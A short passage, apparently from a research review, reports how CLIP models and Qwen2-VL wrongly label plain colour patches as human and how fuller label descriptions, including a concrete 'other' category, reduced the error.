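Chen and colleagues came closer to comparing different ways of asking, using plain colour patches. Including "other" in the list of labels did not reliably stop the models from labelling the patches human, and letting Qwen2-VL describe the patches freely was no more reliable. For the CLIP models, fuller category descriptions, including a concrete description of "other", solved the problem. Similarly, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that extra labels for photographs worked best when they named what the picture showed.
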